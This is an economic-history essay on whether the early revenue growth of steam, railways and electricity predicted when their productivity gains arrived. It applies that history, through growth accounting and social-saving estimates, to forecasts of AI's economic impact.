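# Early revenue growth of past general-purpose technologies as a guide to the timing of economic transformation

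## What early revenue and economy-wide impact are, and how economists connect them

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy comes to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples, and many economists now add artificial intelligence (AI). Sales are usually among the first things that can be measured about such a technology. Its effect on national output per hour of work, if it has one, appears in the statistics later, and for steam and electricity this took decades. The rapid growth of AI revenue since 2022 has renewed interest in how soon the economy should change when sales of a new technology grow very fast.

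The term "general-purpose technology" comes from *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg 1992), which gave such technologies three properties. The first, pervasiveness, means that many industries use the technology as an input because it performs a generic function, such as continuous rotary motion for the steam engine and later the electric motor, or binary logic for electronic circuits. The second, scope for technical improvement, means that the function keeps getting cheaper or better, so industries for which it was once too costly begin to buy it. The third, innovational complementarity, means that an advance in the technology makes research and development in the industries that use it more productive, and vice versa. For example, electric motors let factory owners put machines where the work required them instead of within reach of a central steam engine's belts and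 shafts, and much of the gain came from the new layouts.

That last property matters a lot for growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the electric dynamo. Better lighting made nearly all work safer and quicker, so productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing bulbs. Once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed higher, but its growth fell back to the old trend. The dynamo led to a series of further changes, each of which raised growth temporarily, and their effects overlapped. A product can therefore sell quickly and reach almost everyone, yet raise growth only for a while.

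### Revenue ramps, run rates and real quantities

A revenue ramp is the path of a technology's sales in the first years or decades after it goes on the market. News reports on young companies mostly give run rates, meaning recent revenue, such as last month's, scaled up to a year. In October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic told Reuters that its run rate was approaching $7 billion, according to Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025). It booked $4.59 billion in revenue over the whole of 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Both figures can be right because sales were growing all year. If growth is smooth, a company that doubles its sales every year ends the year with a run rate about 1.4 times its revenue over the previous twelve months, and one that grows tenfold a year ends with about 2.6 times. Comparisons with the past need booked revenue, because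 that is what railway companies recorded in their accounts.

Revenue is price times quantity, whereas productivity concerns quantities. If the price of a unit of computing halves in a year and customers buy twice as many units, revenue stays the same even though users get twice the computing. When a technology is getting cheaper, growth in sales therefore understates growth in what buyers receive. Statisticians try to correct for this by dividing sales by a quality-adjusted price, the price of a constant amount of performance, to get a real quantity.

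### From sales to productivity growth

The standard bridge between sales and productivity is growth accounting. It splits growth in labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, into a part that comes from more capital per hour and a remainder that measured labour and capital do not explain, called total factor productivity. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, of the US Federal Reserve, used a version of it in 2000 to isolate information and communications technology (ICT), and the economic historian Nicholas Crafts carried their method back to earlier technologies. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, sets out the algebra. With the possible spillovers written as a separate term, one technology's contribution to annual growth in labour productivity is

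contribution = (s × k) + (D × a) + z

In the first product, s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital embodying the technology, and k is the growth of that capital per hour worked. Together they measure capital deepening, such as more locomotives or computers per worker. In the second, D is the Domar weight, the producing industry's gross sales divided by GDP, and a is the growth of total factor productivity in that industry. The last term, z, is spillovers, the productivity gains in industries that use the technology beyond what its capital earns its owners.

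The Domar weight counts all of an industry's sales, including sales to other firms, even though GDP counts only final output. It includes sales to other firms because a cheaper input lowers costs for every firm that buys it. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) defines the AI sector's weight in the same way, and in its model that weight can keep growing when AI developers use AI to make more AI.

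Take an industry with sales of 0.5 per cent of GDP whose total factor productivity grows by 20 per cent a year. The second product is 0.005 × 20, or 0.1 percentage points a year. Twenty per cent is extremely fast, but it has a precedent. The estimates of Oliner and Sichel that Crafts reprints imply about 19 per cent a year for American ICT producers between 1974 and 1990 (a contribution of 0.27 points divided by a weight of 1.4 per cent). Nobody could detect a tenth of a point in national statistics, which vary by more than that from year to year. To add a full percentage point by this route alone, the industry's sales would have to reach 5 per cent of GDP. If sales relative to GDP doubled every year, the industry would reach that size in a little over three years. If they grew by 30 per cent a year, it would take nearly nine.

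Steam's early impact was small, adding roughly 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1760 and 1800. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, give the British steam industry a Domar weight of 0.2 per cent for that period and steam capital an income share of 0.1 per cent. Productivity in the industry grew by about 3 per cent a year and steam capital per hour by about 4 per cent. Multiplying the industry's productivity growth by its Domar weight gives a contribution of 0.006 percentage points, and multiplying the growth in steam capital per hour by its income share gives another 0.004.

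It would be a mistake, though, to assume that productivity growth (a) stays constant as D rises. For British railways, Crafts takes D directly from gross receipts, which averaged 4 per cent of GDP in 1850–70. Railway productivity grew by 3.5 per cent a year in that period, so the product was 0.14 percentage points a year. In 1870–1910 receipts were 6 per cent of GDP, but productivity growth had dropped to 1 per cent and the product to 0.06 points. Railway capital per worker had also almost stopped growing. Revenue alone would therefore have given the false impression that the railways' contribution to growth was still rising.

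Sales figures give D almost directly and are a rough guide to s, since the income that capital earns depends on how much of it firms have bought. They can't give reliable estimates of a or k without quality-adjusted prices, and they leave out z, which can be a large omission. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, estimates that electricity contributed 0.98 percentage points a year to American growth in 1919–29, and about 0.7 points of that was spillover from the reorganisation of factories around electric motors.

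Multiplying an industry's productivity growth by its Domar weight also rests on assumptions. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that the product gives the first-order effect on the whole economy when markets are competitive and returns to scale are constant. Bottlenecks, network effects and barriers that stop workers and capital from moving can make the true effect larger or smaller. Bontadini and colleagues report that an OECD study of AI added terms for such distortions and found that in most cases they changed the result relatively little. This gives some support for using the approximation for small shocks, but it is less reliable for a technology that reshapes many industries at once.

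### Revenue as a leading indicator

A firm pays for a tool when it expects the tool to be worth at least its price, so sales give a lower bound on the value that customers expect to get. Download counts and laboratory tests provide no such bound. Growth accounting uses the same reasoning when it measures what capital adds to output by capital's share of income, because firms in a competitive market keep buying machines until the last one just earns its cost. Revenue figures also come out quickly, whereas productivity statistics need years of data before a change of trend is distinguishable from noise. Because D is one of the factors in the formula, an industry with tiny sales cannot have a large direct effect. Any large effect would have to come through spillovers or through use that nobody pays for.

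Bontadini and colleagues use the weights to argue that AI will affect the economy faster than steam did. Making and delivering software already accounts for about 4 per cent of GDP in some economies, a share that British steam reached only in the 1860s, a century after its introduction. If AI mainly improves the making of software and other commercial knowledge, it starts with a large weight, and they estimate that it could add as much as one percentage point a year to American labour productivity growth. Their reasoning about the weights is sound, but it is based on a much bigger industry that AI may change rather than on what AI developers earn, and the result depends on how much AI speeds up that industry. If they are right, the developers' revenue understates AI's effect on the economy.

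Early revenue is an imperfect guide to economic impact because sales reflect the value buyers expect, and buyers can be early or wrong. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 80 per cent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Some of those firms were presumably paying to learn, which is sensible but does not raise output that year.

Revenue sets a floor only on gross value, before subtracting the value of whatever the new technology replaces. If a firm pays $100 for software that saves it $100 of clerical work, it breaks even and the economy gains nothing. Much early revenue replaces older spending in this way. Steam engines competed with water wheels, which for a long time remained the cheaper source of power for most users. Crafts cites G. N. von Tunzelmann's 1978 estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only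 about 0.1 per cent lower if Watt had never improved the steam engine. Crafts also points out that growth accounting measures a gross contribution, since it implicitly assumes that investment in the new capital did not displace investment in the old.

Timing is the hardest difficulty, because the gains from a general-purpose technology come only after complementary investment in new layouts, processes, skills and software, which each firm using the technology has to work out for itself. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected this to go slowly even in a well-functioning market, because producers and users of the technology each capture only part of what their inventions are worth to the other side, and each finds it hard to forecast what the other will do. Innovation on both sides is then "too little, too late". Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found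 large productivity effects from steam, electricity and ICT, all with a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. He had earlier estimated the lag at about 80 years after Watt's engine for steam, and about half that after the first commercial power stations for electricity. He attributes the lags to the time that reorganisation takes, the gradual improvement of the technology and the slow fall of its quality-adjusted price.

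Productivity growth may even weaken while a new technology is being adopted. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date the American electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and the information technology era from 1971, and find a productivity slowdown at the start of both. Revenue from a new technology can therefore grow steeply for years while national productivity statistics disappoint, as happened in the computer industry during the Solow paradox. The timing alone does not show that the new technology caused either slowdown.

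Revenue overstates a technology's economic impact when it replaces older spending, and understates it when prices fall or the technology has spillovers. Slow reorganisation delays the impact without changing its size. Judging which of these effects dominates requires evidence from the history of particular technologies.

### Two meanings of transformation

How soon to expect economic transformation also depends on how much change the term requires. In its weaker sense, it means a measurable rise of roughly one percentage point in annual national productivity growth that economists can trace to the technology. This is better called "economy-wide impact". In the figures that Crafts reprints, American labour productivity growth in the non-farm business sector rose from 1.36 per cent a year in 1974–90 to 2.43 per cent in 1996–2001, which is about the largest impact of this kind so far.

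The stronger sense is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that if AI came to replace human labour in most domains, the closest parallels would be the industrial revolution and the Neolithic revolution, when people adopted farming. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) models the two senses as separate scenarios. In one, AI has an effect the size of ICT's; in the other, a new industrial revolution, annual growth in GDP per head rises to about 2.3 times its former rate.

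Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) bases one scenario on the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which adds 0.12 percentage points to trend growth in world GDP of 2.07 per cent a year, and another on Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade. If growth compounds at the trend rate, the world economy doubles in about 34 years. With an extra percentage point of growth it doubles in about 23 years, and at 30 per cent a year it doubles in less than three.

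Railways, electricity and computers are evidence about economy-wide impact, but they offer little direct evidence about transformative AI, because no single one of them multiplied the growth rate. Crafts estimates that even steam, the technology most people associate with the industrial revolution, added only 0.38 percentage points a year to British productivity growth at its peak in 1850–70, excluding any spillovers. A machine that could do most human work would differ in kind from all of these technologies, and electricity's slow payoff does not prove that such a machine's payoff would also be slow.

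## Railways: fast revenue and a disputed contribution to growth

Railways brought steam power into transport, and records of their revenue go back almost to the beginning. Britain's first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and the government began collecting national railway statistics in 1843. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives these statistics alongside modern estimates of GDP. The percentages below are calculated from its figures, and "capital" means the total invested in railways by the year in question.

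| Year | Miles open | Receipts (£ million) | Receipts as % of GDP | Receipts as % of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 2,044 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| 1845 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | 9.8 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 12.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| 1855 | 8,280 | 20.5 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | 26.4 | 3.5 | 7.6 |

Only rough figures are possible for the years before 1843. If each mile of line earned as much in 1835 and 1840 as it did in 1843, receipts were about £0.7 million in 1835 (0.2 per cent of GDP) and £3.3 million in 1840 (0.6 per cent). By 1850, twenty years after the Liverpool and Manchester opened, receipts had reached 2.4 per cent of GDP. Receipts grew by about 16 per cent a year from 1843 to 1850 and by just under 8 per cent a year in the following decade. Their share of GDP kept rising, and Crafts gives an average of 6 per cent for 1870–1910.

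American railways took in even more relative to the economy. In the 1890 railway accounts used in *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024), maintenance cost $271 million, or 39 per cent of transportation expenses, which were therefore about $695 million. Adding the $285 million that the railways earned for their owners and lenders gives receipts of nearly $1 billion, or roughly 8 per cent of GDP. This estimate leaves out taxes and some smaller items, so the true total was probably a little higher.

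### The Railway Mania as a forecast

British railway companies needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament approved each year is a good measure of speculative enthusiasm. Approvals rose from 91 miles in 1843 to 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, then fell to 8 in 1850. Construction lagged behind approval, so investment peaked in 1847, at £44 million, or about 7.3 per cent of GDP. Nearly all of it came from private individuals.

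*The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko 2012) reports that promoters promised investors, on average, that a mile of line would cost about £20,000 to build and bring in £2,000 a year. Many investors apparently hoped for £3,000. Building costs turned out to be 50 to 100 per cent higher than promised, and receipts on the new lines seem mostly to have been between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile. Annual receipts were therefore about £2.50 to £5 for every £100 of capital, instead of the promised £10, and the company still had to pay its running costs out of them.

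The East Anglian Railway did worse than most. Its promoters planned to build 87 miles of line for £764,400 and forecast yearly receipts of £93,074 and profits of £58,506. By the end of 1848 the company had opened 68 miles at a cost of £1,247,382. In 1855, after several years of service and in a stable economy, receipts were £46,694, or £687 a mile, compared with a forecast of £1,070 a mile.

Investors had some reason to believe the forecasts. An earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, was about half as large and collapsed before most of its lines were finished, but the lines made money once they opened. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls that mania giant and wildly speculative but finds that it paid investors well. In 1845, the latest evidence therefore suggested that sceptics had been wrong about railways before. But that evidence came from the established lines, which kept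 earning well, while the new ones earned far less, presumably because the first companies had taken the busiest routes. Odlyzko's two studies disagree about the level of receipts per mile, but in both the national average fell steeply after 1845, by 27 per cent over three years in one and 40 per cent over five in the other.

The railways had many critics, and *The Times* was the most prominent. Many of them argued that the country could not spend another £80–100 million a year on railways without ruining the rest of the economy. Supporters replied that Britain had spent more than £100 million in a single year fighting Napoleon, when it was poorer. Odlyzko thinks the most influential critics misjudged the danger, and that their warnings may even have encouraged investment. He argues that investors already had reliable figures showing that demand for transport would be too small to produce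 the expected revenue, but ignored them for several years.

Campbell (2012), in *Myopic rationality in a Mania*, takes a more favourable view of the investors. He finds that they correctly anticipated short-term changes in dividends and priced shares accordingly, but could not predict changes further ahead. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, examined extensive records of share buyers and found that very few could be described as naive, and that railway insiders did no better than other investors. Experienced people with their own money at stake could predict dividend changes only about a year ahead, which matters more here than whether their behaviour was rational.

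The best-known index of railway share prices fell by 64 per cent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Dividends on the major lines also fell but did not disappear. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares in a line that had paid 10 per cent for some years, and by late 1849 she doubted that it would pay anything that half-year. Many people blamed accounting fraud, above all by the promoter George Hudson, who had stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko thinks fraud hid the disappointing results for a while but did not cause them. The cause was an expansion that tripled the length of the network with lines that cost too much and earned too little. Profitable companies also expanded, and the new branches reduced their returns. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial failure in mid-Victorian Britain?*, argue that the managers were defending their position against rivals and that not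 expanding might have been worse for shareholders.

In 1855 *The Economist* still judged that commercially the railways were "great failures", although they took more than three times as much money that year as in 1845. Gross receipts per £100 of capital had fallen from £6.90 to £4.80 by 1848 and did not recover until 1855. Total receipts rose in every year of the slump because each new line added some revenue, however little it returned to investors. Investors were not put off for long. A further mania in the 1860s added about as much mileage as the one in the 1840s, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022).

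### How social saving works

Receipts record what customers paid. To find out what the country gained, the economic historians Robert Fogel and Albert Fishlow developed the idea of social saving in the 1960s. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, defines it as the extra amount that society would have to pay to do what it did after an innovation without having the innovation. As a formula,

social saving = (old cost per unit − new cost per unit) × quantity after the innovation

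Suppose railways carry 100 million ton-miles of goods a year (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile) at 1 cent each, and canal boats and wagons would charge 3 cents. Shippers pay the railways $1 million. Without railways, moving the same goods would cost $3 million. The social saving is the difference, $2 million, or 2 per cent of a national income of $100 million.

The formula assumes that shippers would have sent just as much at three times the price. If they would have sent only 50 million ton-miles at 3 cents, they save the full 2 cents on each of those, or $1 million. They send the other 50 million only because rail is cheaper, and value each at between 1 and 3 cents. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the average gain on this extra traffic is 1 cent, or $0.5 million in total. Customers therefore gain $1.5 million, and the social saving of $2 million overstates their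 gain by a third. The railways' receipts are $1 million in both calculations, and neither gain can be worked out from company accounts, which do not record the price of the alternative or the traffic that would have disappeared.

The social saving overstates the gain to consumers by more when prices fall further and when demand is more sensitive to price. Leunig estimates the effect for British rail passengers in 1865, when the price of travel had fallen to an eighth of its former level and a 1 per cent price cut raised travel by 1.3 per cent. On those figures, the social saving is 4.5 times the gain to consumers.

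In growth-accounting terms, social saving corresponds to the industry's productivity growth times its Domar weight. It leaves out capital deepening, on the assumption that investors would have earned a normal return elsewhere.

### Fogel, Fishlow and Hawke

Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railways. He assumed that goods would have travelled by water and wagon, that some farmland too far from water would have gone out of use, and that Americans might have dug more canals. Hornbeck and Rotemberg give his answer as 2.7 per cent of GDP, which is surprisingly small if railways are thought to have driven American growth. It equals little more than a year's growth at the rate they report for manufacturing productivity, about 2.2 per cent a year.

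Fishlow made a similar calculation for 1859, and Gary Hawke did so for England and Wales, concentrating on 1865. Leunig (2006), in *Time is money*, reports a reviewer's comment that Hawke's result was roughly double those of Fogel and Fishlow. Much of the difference came from passengers, and depended on how comfortable first-class rail travel was assumed to be. If it was only as comfortable as the inside of a stagecoach, the saving on passenger travel was 1.6 per cent of GDP. If it matched a post-chaise, a private carriage that cost about six times as much as a coach, the saving was 5.8 per cent. When Fishlow used a lower price for the post-chaise, Hawke's figure fell by half. Another critic, Terry Gourvish, concluded that the passenger saving could safely be placed only between 0.6 and 14.2 per cent of GDP. That may be too pessimistic, but it is a fair warning about estimates that depend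 on the assumed price of hypothetical journeys.

Fishlow's choice of alternative was also a problem, because he had assumed that trains were cheaper for passengers than boats. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton, studying American travel in 1890, found that canal boats and steamboats were cheaper, and that people overwhelmingly took the train anyway. Travellers paid more for the train because it was faster, so a comparison of fares alone would wrongly show that passenger railways had made the country poorer.

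Leunig revised the British estimates to include the value of time saved. Hawke had given saved time no value, arguing that workers could not choose their hours and so produced no more when they arrived sooner. Leunig replies that people value leisure too, and that modern studies put its value at about half their take-home hourly wage. He also compared third-class rail travel with walking rather than coach travel, because he thinks those passengers would otherwise have walked. One railway manager told Parliament in 1840 that his third-class customers were mostly handloom weavers who would otherwise have walked into Manchester each week, losing at least half a day.

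With these changes the passenger saving reached 14 per cent of national income in 1912, with 10 points from time and 4 from lower fares. The gain to consumers, which allows for journeys that people would not otherwise have made, was 6 per cent. Most of the saved time was leisure, which GDP does not count, so the 14 per cent does not measure lost output. It is closer to what travellers would have been willing to give up to keep their trains. Most of this benefit came late, as poorer people began to travel.

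### Did cheap transport change the rest of the economy?

Fogel regarded his figure as an upper limit, because it assumed that Americans would have kept shipping the same goods at higher prices. The economic historian Paul David disputed this in a 1969 review. If factories become more efficient as they grow, cheaper transport lets them serve larger markets and cut their costs, and freight bills don't include that saving. Hawke replied that in Britain railways had little effect on where industry located, since canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to become manufacturing centres. This is a reasonable defence for a small country with good waterways, but it is less convincing for the American interior, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg find that railways helped American counties on navigable water less than others.

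Testing David's point requires a measure of how railways changed each place's opportunities. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016) used market access, which for each county is roughly the sum of the populations of all other counties, each weighted less the more it costs to send goods there. A new line in Ohio can therefore raise market access in Iowa without any new track there. Their model assumes that markets work efficiently and only land cannot move, so the benefits of better access end up in land prices. They estimate that without railways, the fall in the value of farmland would have cost the country 3.2 per cent of national income a year. This is close to Fogel's estimate, although their method was very different.

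Hornbeck and Rotemberg kept the concept of market access but dropped the assumption that markets are efficient. Using census data, they found that manufacturers in the average county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of sales. They interpret the gap as a sign that producers were too small, perhaps because they could not borrow or because they faced little competition and kept prices high. When such a producer expands, each extra dollar spent on inputs creates more than a dollar of output. Railways led many such producers to expand, although they did not narrow the gap, and the surplus did not go to railways or landowners.

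In the model, the country would have used about two-thirds fewer inputs in 1890 without railways, a fall of 1.11 in logarithms. The value of inputs exceeded their cost by an average of 0.132 of sales, and total sales were about 1.6 times GDP because firms sell to one another. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.234, a loss of about 21 per cent of GDP. Accounting for differences between counties raises the estimate to 26.7 per cent. *Amplified Gains from Transportation* (Hornbeck, 2025) still gives 27 per cent, or 24 per cent if Fogel's extra canals had replaced the railways.

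Most of that loss comes from a smaller population. The calculation assumes that people would have left, or never immigrated, until wages matched their actual 1890 level, which requires a population 66 per cent smaller. With the population held at its actual level, the loss is 5.5 per cent. Adding Fogel's 2.7 per cent for the extra resources spent on transport gives 8.2 per cent, three times his estimate. If the population had been a third smaller, the loss would have been 14 per cent. The result also depends on whether farms were as constrained as factories. With no such gaps outside manufacturing, the 26.7 per cent falls to 16.5. The effect would shrink further if producers' margins were ordinary returns that the census failed to record as costs.

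The 8.2 per cent estimate is the better one to compare with Fogel's, since both describe a country of the same size. The 26.7 per cent estimate measures the value of having had a much bigger economy, and does not mean that output per hour would have been 27 per cent lower without railways. Even so, the work makes a strong case that social saving is not an upper limit on the gains from railways. On the 26.7 per cent estimate, railways captured only 7 per cent of the return they created, with a private return of 3.5 per cent a year on their capital against a social return of 48 per cent. Their share would be larger with population held fixed, but their income would still leave out most of the gain.

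### Steam and railways in growth accounting

Unlike these estimates, Crafts's growth accounting shows when the gains arrived, although it leaves out the kind of spillovers David and Hornbeck had in mind. Crafts finds that railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth in 1830–50, 0.26 points in 1850–70 and 0.07 points in 1870–1910. Almost all of the 1830–50 contribution was capital deepening, as Britain built a network whose capital stock reached 30 per cent of GDP by 1855. Slightly more than half of the 1850–70 contribution came from running railways more efficiently, as better engines, track, brakes and signals allowed faster and heavier trains.

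Stationary steam engines took much longer to spread. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power to British industry as water did until 1830. Early engines were expensive to run. Watt's burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, while the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed about 5. Even in 1870, almost half of all steam power was in mining and cotton. Stationary engines contributed only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in 1800–30 and 0.12 in 1850–70. Steamships also spread slowly, because early ones had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo.

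Adding steamships raises steam's peak contribution, in 1850–70, from 0.38 to 0.41 points a year. The railways' contribution was largest in the same period, twenty to forty years after the Liverpool and Manchester opened, compared with a lag of about eighty years for steam. Railways peaked sooner because the steam engine was already well developed when they arrived and because investors built the network quickly. On this evidence, the Mania was bad for shareholders but probably brought the national benefit forward. The railways' own efficiency gains in 1850–70 were 0.14 points a year, nearly a fifth of the economy's average total factor productivity growth of 0.75 points in 1831–73. Leunig, who includes the time passengers saved, puts the railways' share at around a sixth between 1843 and 1912.

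### What receipts would have told an observer in 1850

An observer in 1850 knew the railways' receipts, their share prices and the government's tax revenue. GDP statistics and price indices did not exist, but a few writers had guessed national income at around £500 million, which was about right. Dividing railway receipts by that estimate would have shown that they were already about 2.5 per cent of national income, and that the share had more than doubled in seven years.

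If receipts had kept growing at the same 16 per cent a year, they would have reached about £56 million in 1860, but the actual figure was £26.4 million. The slump in share prices was too pessimistic a guide, because it came at the start of the twenty years in which railways did most for British productivity.

The level of receipts was a better guide than either. Even with railway productivity growing by 3.5 per cent a year, as it did after 1850, receipts would have had to reach 29 per cent of GDP before efficiency gains in the railways alone could add a percentage point to annual growth. An observer in 1850 who knew the formula could have ruled that out, but could not have ruled out large spillovers. Growth in receipts was a misleading guide to timing, because it halved after 1850 while the railways' contribution to productivity growth rose by more than half.

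## Electricity: forty years from the first power stations to the factory productivity boom

Twenty years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, British railways had revenue equal to 2.4 per cent of GDP. American electricity suppliers had revenue equal to about 0.4 per cent of US GDP at the same age. Electricity is the example economists cite most often when they argue that a large effect on productivity can come late. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, Krugman (2026) notes that several writers on AI have relied heavily on this example. He calls it a good choice but thinks other episodes deserve equal weight.

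Some experts had doubted that an electricity supply business was possible. Shortly before the first ones opened, William Preece, a leading British electrical engineer, called the idea of dividing a current among many small lamps an "ignis fatuus", or will-o'-the-wisp. On 4 September 1882, Thomas Edison's company opened the first commercial central power station in the United States, on Pearl Street in New York's financial district. After a month it had 59 customers with about 400 lamps, although its dynamos could power about 7,200, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. By 1884 it had more than 500 customers. The station did not make money at first, but it showed investors that the system worked, and Edison licensed others across the country.

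### What suppliers earned, and who paid

The federal census of central electric light and power stations began with the year 1902, so comparable figures do not exist for five and ten years after the first stations opened. *Scientific American Reference Book* (Hopkins and Bond) reprints the 1902 results. The country's 3,620 stations had a gross income of $85.7 million, of which $78.7 million went to private stations and the rest to municipal ones. Later censuses put private stations' income at about $160 million in 1907 and $274 million in 1912. American national product in those three years was roughly $22 billion, $30 billion and $39 billion, so private stations' income rose from just under 0.4 per cent of it to 0.5 and then 0.7 per cent. That income grew by about 15 per cent a year in the first five years and 11 per cent a year in the next five.

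In 1902 lighting made up 83 per cent of earnings from operations. Customers paid $25.5 million for arc lamps, the very bright lights used mainly in streets, and $44.7 million for incandescent lamps. Everything else, including current for motors, brought in $14 million.

Street railways and many manufacturers hardly appear in these accounts because they mostly generated their own electricity. Railway passengers paid for it through their fares. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) estimates that manufacturers produced the current for 60 to 70 per cent of factory motor capacity between 1899 and 1909. The suppliers' income therefore excluded most of the early use of electricity that would later matter for productivity. Factories became customers in large numbers afterwards. At the end of 1923, central stations served 429,500 industrial establishments, 9.7 million homes, and 1.9 million shops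 and offices, according to the newspaper report *Magnitude of Electric Industry*.

Revenue also grew more slowly than output because prices fell. Output rose by a factor of 2.3, from 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 to 5.9 billion in 1907, according to *Electric Plants in the United States*, a newspaper summary of the second census. Private stations' income only doubled over the same period. If municipal stations grew at a similar pace, income per kilowatt-hour fell by roughly an eighth in those five years.

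### From one large motor to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken line shaft stopped a whole room. Engineers' estimates of the power needed just to keep the shafts moving ranged from a third to three-quarters of the engine's output.

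The first electric factories replaced only the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to the machines. Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, and in 1885 Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable direct-current motors of more than one horsepower. A textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, took current from a dam upriver and used one motor to drive 1,200 looms through its old shafts and belts. Small workshops often saved money by buying current, because small steam engines wasted so much fuel. A large factory with an efficient engine had little reason to change unless electricity could bring it cheap power from a distance.

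During the 1890s manufacturers began dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. General Electric's works at Schenectady, probably the first large plant to adopt it, had 43 motors spread over about 40 shops. Managers could shut down one shop while others worked overtime, and could put machines for related operations together. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so the saving came to less than 1 per cent of total cost.

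The last step, unit drive, gave every machine its own motor. This was expensive because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as driving machines in groups. Machines in a group rarely needed full power at the same moment, so their shared motor could be fairly small, whereas a separate motor had to meet its own machine's peak. In the 1890s most engineers advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines.

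The advantage of electric drive came from the changes it allowed in the rest of the factory. Without shafts overhead, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes anywhere in the building and move a machine without disturbing its neighbours. Buildings could be lighter because the roof no longer carried the shafting, and plants could spread out on a single storey. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without adding any floor area. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have chosen electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

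Devine's figures can be used to compare the spread of motors with manufacturing productivity. His productivity indexes, from the economist John Kendrick, equal 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | about half | 187 | 49 |
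| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The share for 1889 is calculated from Devine's horsepower figures. Output per hour grew by about 1.3 per cent a year in 1899–1909, 1.1 per cent in 1909–19 and 5.6 per cent in 1919–29. Factories produced 64 per cent more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 per cent fewer hours of work and only 8 per cent more capital. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years, rose by half in that decade. This is what we would expect if manufacturers were getting more out of their buildings and machines by rearranging them, although the figures don't show that electricity was the reason.

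### David's explanation of the delay

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this history to argue that computers might also take decades to raise productivity. He suggested that an observer in 1900 might have remarked that dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", although only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light in 1899. David dated the start of the technology to the incandescent lamp of 1879 and the first generating stations in New York and London in 1881. Factory electrification had no visible effect on manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, forty years later, when slightly more than half of factory power was electric.

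His explanation starts with the old factories. A manufacturer whose steam-driven plant still worked well could not profitably scrap it. Putting in a motor and keeping the shafts saved only some fuel, and the larger gains, from a better layout, usually required a new building. Industries that were expanding and building new plants anyway therefore electrified fastest. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and it did as regional utilities built large stations and sold power over wider areas. Engineers and factory architects also needed practice in designing for the new system. All three conditions improved during the 1910s, and manufacturers then used the new designs in the building boom after the First World War.

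David also found that total factor productivity accelerated more in manufacturing industries where electric motor capacity grew faster. From this relationship, he calculated that electrification could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing as a whole, or about 2.5 of the 5 percentage points by which annual productivity growth rose between 1909–19 and 1919–29.

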